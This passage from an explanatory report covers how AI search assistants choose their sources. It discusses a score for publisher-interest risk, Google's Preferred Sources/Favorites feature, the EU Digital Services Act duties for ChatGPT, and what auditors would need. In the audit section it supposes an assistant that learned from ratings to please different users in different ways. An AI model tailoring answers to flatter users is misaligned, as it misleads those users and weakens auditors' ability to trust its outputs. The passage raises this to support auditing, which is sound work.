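*I* is the strength of the publisher's interest, *A* is how strongly the page argues for one side, *O* is how poorly it discloses the interest and *P* is how independent it appears. Suppose a supplement company runs what looks like an independent review site. If the site is rated 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75 on these measures, in that order, its score is 0.73. If it fully disclosed its owner, *O* and the score would both be 0, even though the company's interest would be just as strong.

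The assistant could then let a page through, add a note about the publisher's interest, exclude the page or send it for review. The same page might be fine for one question and risky for another, so the method doesn't label whole websites.

Two reviewers divided up 200 real pages from 20 searches and could score 186 of them. About 39% of the scored pages got 0.50 or higher. That share was 55% for pages about products but only 20% for pages about health, finance or local services. Excluding every page at or above 0.50 kept 61.7% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages counting for more, and left at least three pages in 19 of the 20 searches. A stricter limit of 0.40 kept only 45.9% of the evidence.

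The 0.50 limit lowered the average risk score, weighted by rank, from 0.346 to 0.099. This doesn't show that an automatic filter would work, because the test removed the pages that reviewers had already scored as risky. Each page had only one reviewer, so it is also unclear whether other people would have agreed with the scores.

Zhou and colleagues didn't generate any answers from the filtered pages. Their method might make answers less accurate, since a company's page about its own product can be more accurate than a stranger's forum post. They propose comparing answers generated from the same pages with no changes, with risky pages removed, and with notes about the publishers' interests.

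### Letting people choose their sources

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people name the websites they want to see more often. In May 2026 Google extended it to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the conversational version of Search. *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on December 1 Google renamed the feature Favorites and merged it with the follow button in Discover, its feed of recommended articles.

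Google used to tell website owners that if a user had chosen their site, their content "can be highlighted" with a badge in AI answers. It now tells them that their content is "more likely to appear as a supporting link", so a user's choice can affect which pages an answer cites as well as how Google labels them. Google doesn't say how large the effect is or whether the chosen site also influences the text of the answer.

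Use of Preferred Sources grew more than sevenfold in 2026, and people were twice as likely to click through to the sites they had chosen, according to Google figures reported in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* (Keverenge, 2026). These figures show that people use the feature, but they don't measure whether it makes answers more accurate. Choosing a health agency may improve someone's answers about ashwagandha, while choosing a supplement shop may make them worse.

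People also can't choose a good source they have never heard of. Southern (2026) argues in *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles* that Preferred Sources rewards publishers that readers already trust. Users can select only whole domains or subdomains, so they could choose all of Reddit but not one carefully moderated forum on it. Publishers can put an "Add to favorites" button on their pages, which gives sites with many visitors an advantage.

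Search Engine Journal found nothing in Google's documentation to suggest that when one user chooses a site, it ranks higher in Top Stories for anyone else. If the same is true of AI answers, the choice is a useful safeguard, because a company that created thousands of fake accounts would influence only the answers those accounts receive.

In October 2026 Google tested a button beside the citations in AI Mode that opens the user's list of preferred sources (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources*). People could then add or remove a website while looking at how an answer had used it. This would lead to better choices only if they opened the page first.

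### What disclosure rules require

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 27 requires platforms to use plain language in their terms and conditions to explain the main factors that determine what they recommend. They must state which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily.

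Article 27 of the DSA applies to Reddit's recommendations because Reddit is an online platform. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated Reddit a very large online platform and ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The DSA treats search engines separately from platforms, and Article 27 refers only to platforms, so it is unclear whether the article applies to ChatGPT. Article 38 does cover very large search engines, and requires those with recommender systems to offer an option that doesn't use profiling. It is unsettled whether choosing sources for an AI answer counts as recommending them.

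Other duties are more likely to reveal how ChatGPT selects sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates, reduce them and pay for independent audits. They argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. These duties start in January 2027. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

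The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. It is less clear how far the rules apply when ChatGPT answers without searching. Assistants with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU are below the threshold for the strictest duties.

Approved researchers will also be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study these risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to request data from Google, so it can investigate whether AI Overviews are taking clicks away from news sites.

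### What an audit would need to see

A general statement that an assistant uses "user feedback" wouldn't reveal whether ratings had made its sources better or worse. An auditor would need:

- the pages that the assistant retrieved, their order, the text that reached the model and the pages it cited
- the ratings and clicks that the company used, the weight it gave them and the ones it removed as suspicious
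- independent judgments of whether the cited pages were accurate
- answers to the same questions for users with different histories, in case the assistant had learned to please them in different ways
- two versions of the system that differ only in whether they learned from user feedback

Comparing the versions would require a large set of questions. If forums supplied 10% of citations in one version and 12% in the other, reliably detecting the difference would require about 3,800 citations from each version, by the standard formula. The real number would be higher, because citations in the same answer aren't independent.

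The DSA lets researchers request existing data, but it doesn't clearly entitle them to a version of the assistant that the company never built. Retraining a large language model without ratings could be very expensive. Retraining only the ranker would cost much less and would be enough to measure how clicks affect which pages the model reads.
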